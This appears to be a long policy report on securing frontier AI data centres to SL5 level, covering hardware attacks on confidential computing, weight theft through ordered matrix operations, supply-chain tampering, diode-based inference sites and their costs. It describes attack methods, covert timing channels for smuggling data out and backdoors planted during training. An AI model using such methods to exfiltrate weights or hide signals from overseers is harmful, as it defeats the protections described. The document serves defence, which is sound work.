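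A second group went further in September 2026. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses $159 of parts, not counting labour, and a device that takes minutes to install. It exploits the processor's inability to tell whether encrypted data is current. On Intel's TDX, the attack let a rogue virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one, in both the default mode and the stronger one. It could also read a victim's memory, but only in the default mode, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026).

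AMD and Intel have not promised a fix for TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel (2025) said the research did not change its own statement that such attacks are out of scope. In an explanation of its memory encryption, Intel says the encryption offers limited confidentiality against an attacker with physical access, and does not protect data integrity or prevent replay. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no software update can change the encryption in existing processors.

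This position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud service, where customers rely on the operator's guards. But these processors do not meet RAND's condition for SL4 and SL5, so the operator has to compensate with locked racks, searches and the two-person rule. Those measures work fairly well against a lone technician but less well against a device already inside the server when it arrived. De Meulemeester and colleagues list tampering in transit as one way to get the necessary access.

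Unlike many cloud customers, a developer with its own site can record the identity of every processor it buys and reject attestations from all others, as Chuang and colleagues also suggest. A key stolen from a server elsewhere would then be useless, but the record would not help if the attacker had extracted a key from one of the developer's own processors before delivery.

These results also strengthen the case for giving the key only to the accelerator. The attacks worked on the host's memory modules, which anyone can unplug. NIST explains that in large AI accelerators, the high-bandwidth memory is in the same package as the chip. An attacker would probably have to open the package to reach that memory, which a state laboratory might manage, but not in a few minutes in a server hall.

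### Attacks without opening the server

Some attacks on confidential computing need only software, so guards and locked racks do not stop them. *Mior* (2026) describes one such attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, which lets whoever controls the host read and change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research on a side channel in TDX, through which a malicious host can infer secrets from how a program uses memory. Intel says programmers can prevent this by following its guidelines. The side channel probably threatens users' requests more than the model's weights, because most of a model's calculations read the same weights in the same order whatever the weights' values, while some steps depend on the words of the request.

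A more basic limit of attestation is that it shows what software a machine runs but not where the machine is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a customer checks a genuine server but then sends data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven methods of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. On an air-gapped network, the attacker would need a compromised machine inside, which makes the attack harder but still possible.

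Attackers can also take over a host through its accelerator. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports an attack that corrupts a workstation GPU's memory despite its error correction, then takes full control of the host. Large AI accelerators use a different kind of memory, so the attack may not work on them. NIST cites earlier research in which similar memory faults on GPUs made models much less accurate, an effect that could be useful to a saboteur.

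### Permitted operations in a harmful order

The host normally sends an accelerator a long sequence of small operations to run. Signatures and encryption do not stop a compromised host from running approved operations in an unapproved order, which Thiergart and colleagues call a composition attack.

An attacker who controls the host could steal a model's weights using only legitimate operations, including matrix multiplication, the most common operation in AI. A layer of a model multiplies its weights, arranged in a grid, by a list of input numbers. If one input is 1 and all the others are 0, the result is exactly one column of the weights. By choosing the inputs and sending out each result, the attacker could collect the whole grid column by column. If the accelerator encrypts its results, the attacker also needs an accomplice who can decrypt them, such as someone with permission to send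 requests. The enclave's bandwidth limit would still slow the theft.

One remedy is for the accelerator's firmware to check that operations arrive in an approved order. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that does this and also avoids having to trust the host processor. It is named after the Chinese company Huawei's accelerators, so an American developer would have to persuade another chipmaker to build something similar. The approach suits inference, which repeats the same sequence of operations for every token, but researchers who change their experiments daily would need a new approved sequence each time.

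The other remedy is to combine many small operations into a few large ones, called fused kernels, which keep their intermediate results inside the chip. Someone then has to verify that no kernel leaks data, alone or in combination with the others. This is far easier with fewer kernels, because 50 small operations can form about 10<sup>17</sup> sequences of ten, while three fused kernels can form only 59,049. A developer can take this approach without the chipmaker's help, although Thiergart and colleagues warn that it may make the software more complex. A major change to the model would also require new kernels and new checks.

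For a site that must be ready by 2028 or 2029, fused kernels look like the safer plan, at least for inference. They do not protect against side channels, because a verified kernel can still leak information through its timing or power use.

### Tampering before installation

All these protections depend on the chip matching its maker's design. Thiergart and colleagues warn that an attacker who can modify an accelerator during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other mechanism. Altering servers in a warehouse or a lorry is easier and can target a single customer. Attestation might not reveal the change, because it covers the chip and its software but not the surrounding board. In the TEE.fail research, attestation still reported the Intel machine as fully trusted with the researchers' device attached.

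Under the draft standard, critical hardware would be physically inspected before first use and periodically afterwards, with X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. These methods have a fair chance of finding an added circuit board, but much less chance of finding a small change inside a Blackwell accelerator, which has about 200 billion transistors. Testing the chip's behaviour can't replace inspection, because a backdoor may respond only to one particular 64-bit number, which a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need up to 585 years to find. NIST reports that many chips with accidental defects already pass manufacturers' tests, even though those defects aren't designed to avoid detection.

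Before accepting a delivery, the developer also tests a sample of the accelerators to confirm that they keep the host out of their memory, produce valid attestations and reject unsigned firmware. Testing a sample is a good way to find a design fault, which affects every chip, but a poor way to find a few altered chips. If an attacker has altered 10 accelerators out of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10 per cent chance of including even one of them. For a 95 per cent chance, the developer would have to inspect about 26,000, and would still have to recognise the alteration.

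Making targeted tampering difficult is more practical. A developer can use its own couriers and tamper-evident seals. After delivery, it can randomly choose which servers go into the weight enclave. Before use, it can inspect only the boards, where changes are easier to see, and rely on the chipmaker's controls for the inside of the chips.

A server's network cards and storage controllers, like its management controller, run their own firmware beneath the operating system. NIST describes attacks on the start-up firmware that become feasible once someone has taken over the management controller. A hardware root of trust, which verifies each piece of software before it runs, guards against altered firmware but not against flaws in firmware that the maker has signed.

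When ordinary controls cannot make a part trustworthy, the draft standard suggests that the developer build a replacement or have one built, and keep the source code needed to maintain it. Few developers could do this for an accelerator. The management controller is a better candidate because it is much simpler and already has open-source firmware.

### Parts from China

IAPS considers hardware made in China especially risky, though it notes that products from elsewhere may also be vulnerable. It recommends that governments map the Chinese components in AI data centres and move their production to more trusted countries. It is concerned that China could tamper with the parts or stop supplying them.

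Replacing every Chinese part would be slow, and some parts matter much more than others. The table reflects a judgement about which parts to prioritise, and it applies to parts from any supplier the developer does not trust.

| Part | What an altered version could do | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator or host processor | Reveal weights or keys | A trusted maker and factory |
| Management controller | Replace firmware, restart or disable servers | Replacement firmware, an isolated network |
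| Network card or optical module | Copy or block traffic | Encryption by the accelerators, spare parts |
| Power supply or pump with a controller | Stop the machines, hide a transmitter | Shielding, spares from another maker |
| Pipe, rack or heat exchanger | Fail early | Ordinary quality checks |

If the accelerators encrypt everything they send, a malicious optical module can copy only encrypted data. An attacker could still make the module fail, but keeping spares from another maker would limit the damage. A developer with a limited budget should therefore replace untrusted controllers before parts that only carry data, such as optical modules.

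The country of manufacture is also an imperfect guide. A server assembled in Mexico or Taiwan may contain Chinese circuit boards, and its seller may not know who made every component. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to keep an inventory of suppliers ranked by risk, assess them continuously, and buy from lists of approved sellers and manufacturers. Contracts should hold subcontractors to the same security requirements, and developers should examine their supply chains down to fourth- and fifth-level suppliers. The US government's Trusted Foundry programme could help with some chips, but private companies can use it only when they work on a government contract.

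### Why buyers have little leverage

Buying from several suppliers, the usual advice, protects availability because one supplier's failure or sabotage does not stop the whole site, but whether it protects secrecy depends on how the components are used. Suppose that each of two suppliers has an independent 10 per cent chance of being compromised. If the developer places an encryptor from each in series on the same cable, a thief needs both to be compromised, and the chance of that is 1 per cent. If the developer runs the same model on accelerators from both suppliers, one compromised supplier is enough, and the chance rises to 19 per cent. A developer that fears theft more than stoppage may therefore be better off with one carefully examined make of accelerator inside the enclave and a second make elsewhere.

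In practice, buyers have little choice of supplier. NVIDIA dominates the market for AI accelerators, three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the leading chips. NIST calls the supply chain for AI hardware concentrated and poorly secured, and says that intense demand has shortened development cycles. While customers are competing for every available chip, a buyer's threat to go elsewhere over a security feature is not very convincing. Thiergart and colleagues accept that the market may make it impossible to buy some parts from a range of suppliers, and ask for other precautions in those cases.

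Long development times further weaken the buyer's position. Hardware features have to be in the design before tapeout, when the maker sends the finished design to the factory. If it takes three and a half years to go from settling the main features to delivering the chips in large numbers, a chip for the start of 2029 would have needed its security features settled by mid-2025, before the draft standard existed. Features requested in December 2026 would arrive in mid-2030. Features that need only new firmware could arrive sooner, if the existing hardware can support them.

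Some developers and cloud companies design their own accelerators, which lets them set the security requirements. They still have to find engineers and wait for the design, and they usually rely on the same factories as other chip designers. A cheaper option is for several developers to ask a chipmaker for the same security features, which gives it one specification to meet and a larger market. The SL5 Task Force includes chip providers and could help with this.

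Chipmakers build protection against physical attack when enough customers will pay for it. In November 2026 AMD announced tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips, designed to protect critical information from sophisticated physical attacks, according to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. These chips are for specialised equipment and could not train a frontier model. Large accelerators need far more power and cooling, so the same methods may not transfer directly. AI developers would have to order protected accelerators in large numbers, and probably accept higher prices or later delivery, before a chipmaker had good reason to develop them.

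## Designs for a whole site: inference first, or training too

How hard it is to combine all these protections in one site depends mainly on the site's purpose. A site that only runs finished models can give up many of the features that make a data centre hard to defend, but researchers training a new model need most of them. A developer could build a small site for inference or a full site for research and training, or prepare now so it can switch to SL5 later.

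### Starting from the losses

Comer and Young presented their roadmap at an MIT workshop in March 2026. They used STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), an MIT method originally meant for preventing accidents. In STPA, designers first list the losses that the owner cannot accept. For an AI site, these might be a stolen copy of the weights, altered answers that nobody notices, and an outage of more than a week. They then work out which conditions could lead to each loss, and what every person, program and machine that gives commands must never do.

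This can lead to a different design from one based on a list of controls. For example, if the servers normally download software updates, a team working from a list would encrypt the connection, check the updates' signatures and log each download. A team that starts from the losses would first ask whether the site needs updates at all. If the software never has to change, the team can remove the connection so that nobody can misconfigure it.

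Comer, who works at RAND, and Young described the steps of a generic AI data centre, removed every step and feature they considered unnecessary, constrained what remained, and repeated the process. They came to think of the data centre as a factory. The site they designed runs intermittently, tolerates delays, and has fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, restricted deliveries and very few staff. They concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose site has "limited upside".

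The evidence that the method works better than others is thin. The presentation mentions agreeing on a strategy in two days instead of two months and quotes praise from executives, but it includes no comparison with a team using another method. It also says that accurate results required subject experts and departing from the standard procedure required a facilitator. A team can also forget to list a loss, so a list such as the draft SL5 standard is still useful for checking the finished design.

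### One request through an inference site

RAND's plan for secure inference data centres, published in August 2026, makes similar choices. It combines strict partitions, data diodes, formally verified exchanges between partitions, and equipment with only the features it needs. The following example shows one plausible way to arrange these parts, with illustrative numbers. An emergency planner wants to ask a model how a chemical leak might spread.

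The planner types the request at a terminal outside the protected area. An intake computer checks the planner's identity, converts the request to plain text, gives it a number and pads it to exactly 16 kilobytes. It then sends the request through a diode into the protected area. Because the receiver can't send confirmation back through the diode, the intake computer sends the message several times or adds extra data that lets the receiver repair errors.

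On the other side, a small program accepts only messages in exactly the right format. An attacker's message reaches this program before anything else inside, so a flaw here would be serious. Tests cannot rule out flaws, because a 16-kilobyte message has 2<sup>131,072</sup> possible values. In formal verification, engineers write an exact specification of what the program should do, then prove mathematically that it does this for every possible input. Another program checks each step of the proof.

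The request then enters the partition that holds the weights. The accelerators there run the same few programs every day, and the model has no tools for acting on other systems. The format check cannot recognise a harmful request, because an instruction meant to trick the model is also plain text. If the trick works, the attacker may get an answer the model should have refused, but without tools the model cannot open a file or contact another computer.

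The answer goes to a release partition, which has no access to the weights. A computer there pads the answer to 16 kilobytes, attaches the request's number and sends it through an outward diode at fixed ten-second intervals. The schedule stops an intruder from hiding information in the timing. If the answer could leave at any of 1,000 milliseconds, the choice of millisecond could carry about ten hidden bits.

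*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a gateway that would remove such timing signals and data hidden in the headers of network messages. The gateway is still a design, and it has a different purpose, which is to help an outside party check what a cluster is being used for. Neither a gateway nor a schedule removes data hidden in the wording of the answers, so the site also needs the limits and checks on outgoing text described earlier.

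At one answer every ten seconds, the site sends out about 13 kilobits per second, so a terabyte of weights would take 19 years to extract. The site would produce 8,640 answers a day, which might be enough for an emergency agency but would be useless for a public chatbot.

*Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) proposes a more extreme version, with no return path to any outside network. Data reaches a terminal by broadcast or through a diode, and the model runs on the terminal itself. This prevents theft over the network, but every terminal holds a copy of the model that somebody could carry away. The design therefore suits small models better than frontier ones.

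### What the restrictions cost

RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access make its design unsuitable for general use. It recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A model at such a site cannot search the web or use a customer's other software. If someone finds a flaw in a verified program, the owner must either run it with the flaw or stop the service until engineers fix it and repeat the proof.

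An inference site can tolerate restricted access more easily than a training site can. Each group of accelerators runs its own copy of the model, so a failed group reduces capacity without stopping the others. If 5 per cent of the accelerators fail each year, a site that starts with 10 per cent more than it needs could run for about two years before anyone had to bring in a replacement.

### Whether the technology is proven

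RAND says that these sites "can be implemented today using proven technologies". This claim is easiest to accept for data diodes, which are existing products. The evidence is also good for formal verification of small components. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes proofs for new cryptographic code in the library that Windows and Azure use. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) used AI systems to complete proofs about production cryptographic code. The proof checker Lean then verified every proof, so nobody had to trust the AI systems' reasoning.

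Larger programs are harder to verify. Galois' *High Voltage* says that verifying even a modest codebase often takes experts years. The project will use AI to try to shorten this to days or weeks for about 1,200 lines of WireGuard, a widely used program for encrypted connections. If it fails, the teams will document the obstacles. No result appears to be public yet. The RAND centre that produced the inference design also conceived and funded this trial, which suggests that it does not consider fast verification a solved problem. However, RAND's minimal, purpose-built components should be easier to verify than the WireGuard code, which its programmers did not write with a proof in mind.

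A proof that code meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is correct. Symbolic Software (2026) reports three bugs in the verified code of libcrux, a cryptographic library made by Cryspen, including an error in the specification itself. Symbolic Software is in a bitter dispute with Cryspen, so its account of the company's conduct needs caution, but others can check the specification against the published standard. Proofs about software also don't cover radio emissions or altered chips.

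The accelerators are the least proven part, because current products do not meet all the requirements for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues consider it an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time. An inference site can partly compensate by having few visitors and permitting few operations, but guards cannot correct a flaw already in the chip when it arrives.

RAND's claim is therefore reasonable for most of the individual parts but not yet for the complete site. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step. In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said it was still an open question whether inference could continue at all at SL5. The RAND design suggests that it can for a few users who accept slow answers and a fixed service.

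### What training and research change

A research site, where people develop and train models, needs nearly everything that the inference design removes. The table compares Comer and Young's choices with the needs of a research site.

| Design question | Comer and Young's choice | Research and training | What the owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Intermittent, tolerates delays | Quick results, runs that last for weeks | Answers that leave only at fixed times |
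| Software and connections | Fixed software, no networking | Code that changes daily, thousands of linked accelerators | Proofs that cover all the code |
| Equipment | Custom, for one purpose | Hardware that can run new kinds of model | A short list of permitted operations |
| Physical inputs | Restricted | Drives full of data, frequent replacement parts | Long periods with the doors closed |
| People | Very few on site | Many researchers and technicians | A group small enough to watch closely |

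Nevo says that leading AI companies can have up to billions of lines of code, compared with the 1,200 in the WireGuard trial. AI provers may get much faster, but engineers can only verify a program if they can say exactly what it should do, and a researcher trying out a new training method often cannot. Formal verification is still useful at a research site for the parts that rarely change, such as the gateway that limits outgoing data and the program that checks signatures. Verifying those parts would make an error in an experiment less likely to open a way out of the enclave.

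Large data imports weaken the inward boundary. A diode can easily carry them, but a format check is no longer enough, because the data can change how the model behaves. Thiergart and colleagues require the operator to screen everything a model might read, including images, code and configuration files, with stricter thresholds for training data. Suppose a developer brings in ten terabytes of text in documents of four kilobytes each. If the screening tools quarantine one document in a thousand, people would have to review 2.5 million documents, which at one minute each would occupy about 20 full-time reviewers for a year. Reviewing only a sample would reduce the work but rely more on the screening tools.

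Training also requires weights to leave the site, because somebody has to carry the new weights to the sites that will run the model. At an inference site, weights arrive once and never need to leave, so guards can treat any outgoing drive as suspicious. Guards at a training site have to distinguish an authorised drive from a stolen one, which depends on good records and honest custodians.

Staffing is another difficulty. Thiergart said it would be extremely hard to get frontier engineers to move to a data centre in the desert. The draft standard allows remote offices, which would make it easier to keep these engineers, but each office is another site to protect.

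These difficulties are a good reason to build for inference first, and such a site might cover more of the work over time. Brookings notes that running models and ongoing research appear to take a growing share of AI computing. But an inference site protects the weights only after they arrive. A thief who can copy them from a poorly protected training cluster has no reason to attack the inference site, and a backdoor inserted during training arrives with the model. The site could still protect users' requests and prevent later tampering. To prevent theft of the weights, the developer also has to secure or delete every other copy.

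### Switching within six months

The SL5 Task Force does not want developers to accept all these restrictions before they need them. Thiergart and colleagues aim for developers to switch within six months of deciding to, while the Task Force's introductory page gives three to six months. Either way, most of the slow work has to be done before that decision. The division in the table is a judgement about what could be done in six months.

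| Part | Needed before the decision | Possible within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Land, enclosed and shielded halls, power and cooling | Final inspections and small repairs |
| Accelerators | Chips with the right security features, on site | Approved firmware and new keys |
| Network | Protected cables, encryptors, a staging area for incoming data | Cutting outside connections, setting the outgoing limit |
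| Software | Tools for testing and signing code, main programs that work offline | Moving current projects |
| Staff | Guards and enough vetted custodians to start | Vetting some of the others |

Vetting staff could easily cause the longest delay. Suppose the site needs 100 custodians, each investigation takes three months and the investigators can handle 20 people at a time. They could clear 40 people during a six-month switch, so the developer would need 60 cleared custodians before it began. The draft allows provisional access during vetting if the company adds other controls, but that would leave a site meant to resist state agents less secure at the start.

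The developer also has to decide who certifies that the switch is complete. Under the draft, the company's chief security officer or the site's security manager does this. Self-certification is fast, but Thiergart and colleagues themselves question whether it provides meaningful assurance. If a government inspector has to approve the site, the inspector should see the plans and the construction long before the switch, because the inside of a finished wall is hard to inspect.

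How the developer uses the site before the switch may matter most. The developer is unlikely to leave an expensive hall empty and would probably run ordinary work there first. During that time, an intruder could hide a transmitter in a server or alter its firmware, and cutting the network later would not remove either. Visitor controls, delivery inspections and guards therefore must be at full strength from the beginning, even while researchers still have internet access. The alternative is to fill the hall with clean equipment at the switch, but this requires a large stock of unused accelerators that lose value every year.

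A switch also cannot recover a model that someone has already stolen. If the developer waits until a dangerous model is finished, the model remains exposed for up to six months. To protect a training run from the first checkpoint, the developer would have to decide at least six months before the run begins. This requires predicting what the model will be able to do, and developers may get that wrong.

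### Nevo's study, pilot and full site

Nevo's plan could shorten this period of exposure by using a small inference site as an "emergency" facility for models that turn out, after training, to need protection. The developer would move the weights there, delete the other copies and accept a slower service until a larger site was ready. This works only if nobody has already stolen the weights and the emergency site has enough accelerators that can run the model.

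Nevo proposes three stages, and the emergency facility belongs to the second. In the first, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (a US government body) and the Departments of Defense and Energy would carry out a feasibility study. They would examine existing government and commercial sites for possible upgrades, write detailed construction requirements, and settle legal powers and how the site would operate. In the second stage, one or both departments would fund or run small pilots that support inference but not pretraining, the main phase of training. The pilots would test individual protections, train staff and host sensitive government work. The third stage would be full-scale construction, as a joint public and private project.

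This order is sensible because a mistake in a small pilot is much cheaper to fix than the same mistake in a full site. RAND's inference design fits the pilot stage well. An inference pilot could show whether the diodes are reliable, whether so few staff can run the building, and whether users accept the delays. It would reveal much less about training, because it wouldn't involve changing research code, huge data imports or a stream of checkpoints. A second pilot with a small training cluster would test these better, and it could start before the full site's design is final.

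The main objection is the time this would take. If the study takes one year, the pilot two and the full site three, one after another, a programme that began in December 2026 would finish in December 2032, years after the Task Force's target of 2028/2029. The government and its partners could save time by securing land and electricity during the study and the pilot, and by ordering the parts of the building that depend least on the results, such as strong floors. They should wait for the pilot before ordering anything that would be expensive to change, such as the partitions around the enclave.

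Nevo also proposes quarterly exercises in which the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA attack strategically important AI systems. They would use undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion, deception and insiders' passwords, and the owner would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. Such an attack on the pilot would be the best test of RAND's claim about proven technologies, and the owner would learn much more from it than from a completed checklist. It would not settle the question, since a foreign service might know of a flaw that the American agencies do not.

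### What no building protects

Even a full SL5 site cannot stop algorithmic insights, the know-how of its researchers, from leaking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways for an attacker to obtain them. A thief may need only a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence operations and the exploitation of weaknesses in a company's staff and procedures as highly feasible for all five classes of attacker, including amateurs. A developer could build a site that resists a billion-dollar operation and still lose a valuable method through a careless remark at a conference.

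The study defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, based on the same attackers as RAND's levels for weights. ISL1 and ISL2 are mostly ordinary good practice. ISL3 adds formal classification of information, a programme against insider threats and a divided network. ISL4 and ISL5 require isolated and shielded facilities, vetting to government standards, and limits on remote work, travel and communication. Some of these measures may need government help and years of preparation.

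A company can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights. Protecting the insights also requires some protection for the weights, because weights can reveal part of how the developer made them.

The main way to protect insights is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the information they need. Suppose 60 researchers all know a complete training method, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of passing it on. The chance that the whole method leaks is about 45 per cent. If the company divides the method into six parts, each known to ten different people, the chance that a particular part leaks is less than 10 per cent, and the chance that all six leak is less than one in a million. The chance that at least one part leaks is still about 45 per cent, and one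 part may be valuable by itself. The company also needs a few people who understand how the parts fit together, and they become the obvious targets.

Compartmentalisation can also slow research, since researchers cannot improve ideas they have not been told about. Thiergart said that the extreme form used in most secret US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree that protecting insights is likely to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights. Whether secrecy justifies the lost productivity depends partly on how long an insight stays valuable. At the average pace up to 2023, a method that halves the computing needed for a given performance is worth about eight months of progress. Protecting such a method may not justify years of restrictions on everyone's work, but protecting one that enabled a new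 and dangerous capability might.

If AI models do most of the research, developers could have a stronger reason to bring it inside the protected site along with inference. Fewer people might need to understand a new method, and the code and experiment records that contain it could stay on the isolated network, so the site would protect a larger share of the know-how.

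## What it would cost and whether the public should pay

An SL5 site costs more to build than an ordinary one, needs special hardware, slows research and opens later. The slower research and later opening are not construction costs, but for a gigawatt site they could easily cost the developer more than the walls and shielding. A public grant towards construction might therefore leave the developer to pay most of the total.

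### The price of an ordinary gigawatt

Nevo says building full-scale SL5 sites would take "tens of billions in funding", but does not itemise the figure, give the number or size of the sites, or separate the cost of security from the cost of the data centres.

An ordinary AI data centre already costs tens of billions of dollars. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks construction through satellite images and permits, puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Of this, $30 billion goes on IT hardware and $14 billion on everything else, including land, the building, and electrical and cooling equipment.

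Other estimates are broadly similar. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), an Investing.com article, reports estimates of $35 billion from the brokerage Bernstein and $50–60 billion from NVIDIA. Foxconn, a Taiwanese server maker, expects a one-gigawatt site with NVIDIA's Vera Rubin systems to cost up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Up to $32 billion of that would go on racks, with as many as 3,557 at about $9.1 million each.

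Most of Nevo's figure could therefore be the price of the data centres themselves. A state would have to pay the full amount to own an SL5 site, but could pay only the added cost of security if it just wants a private site to be more secure. A pilot is far cheaper in either case. At $44 million per megawatt, a 10-megawatt inference pilot would cost $440 million before any special protection, and $880 million if security doubled the price.

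### The added cost of the building

Prices for the US government's SCIFs give a rough idea of the extra construction cost. *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), a guide from the American accounting and consulting firm Plante Moran, puts a large SCIF at around $500 per square foot, and small or complex ones often above $1,000. If a gigawatt site had 4 million square feet of buildings and all of it had to meet SCIF rules, the bill would be $2 billion at the lower price and $4 billion at the higher one. These prices are for complete rooms, so they include some walls that the site would need anyway, but they do not allow for the very large power and cooling connections of an AI hall.

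The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) suggests a cost at the upper end of that range. It expresses the extra cost as a multiple of the price of an ordinary office building. For a large, shielded SCIF in the United States, construction adds 1.4 times the office price, and security labour, such as watching the builders, adds another 0.9 to 1.3 times. If an office costs $400 per square foot today, the extra cost is $920 to $1,080 per square foot, or about $3.7–4.3 billion for the whole site.

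The guidance expired in 2014, and the Corps did not write it for data centres, so the result is only a rough check. But it shows that supervising the builders can cost nearly as much as the special construction, which is consistent with how hard it is to search thousands of workers.

The two methods together give a range of $2 billion to $4.3 billion. That would add 14 to 31 per cent to the $14 billion that Epoch AI allows for everything except IT hardware, but at most 10 per cent to the cost of the whole site.

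### What a month of delay costs

Suppose the site's chips and the equipment around them cost $30 billion and lose their value evenly over four years. They would then lose $625 million of value a month, whether or not they are used. The table shows how many months of idle chips would cost as much as a given increase in the price of the building.

| Increase on the $14 billion | Extra cost | Equivalent delay with idle chips |
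|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $1.4 billion | 2.2 months |
| 20 per cent | $2.8 billion | 4.5 months |
| 30 per cent | $4.2 billion | 6.7 months |

A developer should therefore be willing to pay a good deal more for a secure building if the extra spending gets it open a few months sooner.

The monthly loss depends heavily on how long the chips last. It is $833 million if they last three years and $357 million if they last seven. Four years seems reasonable based on Foxconn's figures. Wccftech reports annual depreciation of about six times the site's $1.3 billion electricity bill, which puts depreciation at $650 million a month.

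However, chips may not stand idle during a delay. They usually arrive at the end of construction, so a late building may tie up little money, as Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment point out in *The Compute Coalition* (2026). The owner still loses because income starts later. In the Carnegie financial model, a three-month delay costs a 100-megawatt American site about $178 million in lifetime value, and a one-year delay about $550 million. For a gigawatt site, ten times the size, that works out to between $460 million and $590 million a month. The monthly cost is therefore about half a billion dollars or a little more, whether one counts idle chips or late income. Adding the two would count much of the same loss twice.

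Accreditation, the official approval of the finished site, is the delay most likely to leave accelerators idle. Plante Moran says it takes 6 to 18 months for most SCIFs, not counting planning and construction. If the accelerators sat in the building throughout, the owner would lose between $3.75 billion and $11.25 billion. Officials could prevent much of this loss by inspecting the empty halls before the accelerators arrive, although some tests for leaking emissions are useful only when the machines are running.

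### Special hardware and slower research

No public price list exists for the special hardware, but most of the smaller items are probably affordable. If a shielded enclosure costs $100,000, for example, it adds about 1 per cent to the price of a $9.1 million rack.

Accelerators with new security features are a harder case because the design work costs the same however many the chipmaker sells. If the features cost $500 million to develop, they would add less than 2 per cent to the $30 billion cost of hardware for a gigawatt site, but would more than double the cost of hardware for a 10-megawatt pilot, which is about $300 million. The first buyer would pay for a design that later buyers could get much more cheaply, so each company gains by letting another go first. This is a good reason for public support even if the developer is rich.

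The cost of slower research is the least certain of the four. Using a newer model, Epoch AI estimates that owning and running a gigawatt site costs about $8.5 billion a year. If the restrictions made the site's work 10 per cent less productive, the owner would in effect waste $850 million a year, or more than $2.5 billion if the loss were 30 per cent. No figure from Anthropic's air-gapped prototypes appears to be public.

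The next table adds up the four costs over four years, the assumed life of one set of chips.

| Cost | Illustrative assumption | Amount over four years |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 15–30 per cent on $14 billion | $2.1–4.2 billion |
| Special hardware | 5 per cent on $30 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Slower research | 10 per cent of $8.5 billion a year | $3.4 billion |
| Later opening | Six months at $625 million | $3.75 billion |

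The total is about $11–13 billion, or 25–30 per cent of the site's original price. Only the construction figure is based on published prices, and those are for offices. With these assumptions, a grant that paid for all the extra construction would cover between a fifth and a third of the total.

### Harm beyond the company

Supporters of public funding argue that companies will buy too little security by themselves and that the state should contribute. They give three reasons: theft or tampering harms people outside the company, a company that pays for protection when its rivals don't may fall behind them, and some of the necessary capabilities exist only in government.

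The first premise is about externalities, which are harms that fall on people other than the decision-maker. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants backdoors in a model for use in a war. The backdoors would not reduce the company's profits in peacetime, so the company has little financial reason to look for them. IAPS adds that a breach can harm national security and the company's competitors.

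Suppose SL5 costs a company $12 billion and reduces the chance of a theft by 10 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $60 billion, the protection is worth only $6 billion to the company, so it will not buy it. If the theft would also do $140 billion of harm to everyone else, the protection is worth $20 billion to society, so somebody should pay for it. A public contribution of a little over $6 billion would be enough to change the company's decision. The externality argument therefore supports public funding for part of the extra cost of SL5, but not for the rest of the data centre.

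Critics can reply that companies already have strong reasons to protect their most valuable property. If a theft in the same example would cost the company $150 billion, the protection would be worth $15 billion to it. The company would buy SL5 without help, and a grant would only increase its profits.

The strength of those reasons depends on the type of attack. An outage stops the company's own work and drives away its customers, so the company bears most of the cost. A competitor that openly sold a stolen model would also take some of its income. But the company might lose no customers if a foreign intelligence service used stolen weights in secret, or if a backdoor was never activated. The first premise is therefore strongest for secret theft and tampering. It is also hard to quantify, because no theft of weights by a state has been publicly confirmed.

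Even a large external harm does not automatically justify a subsidy. Governments usually make a factory pay to clean up its pollution, and they could treat AI developers the same way. Unlike pollution, however, this harm comes from a foreign state attacking the company. Taxpayers normally fund defence against foreign states, and nobody expects a power company to buy its own air defences. Still, the developer chose to create something that foreign states want to steal, and earns money from it. Sharing the cost between taxpayers and developers seems fairer than making either pay all of it.

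### Anthropic's six-week delay

The second premise is that paying for security puts a company at a disadvantage if its rivals don't do the same. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank that also published Nevo's proposal, says companies that invest enough to stop top Chinese state-backed hackers "risk falling behind". Nevo makes the same argument, but neither estimates how large the disadvantage would be.

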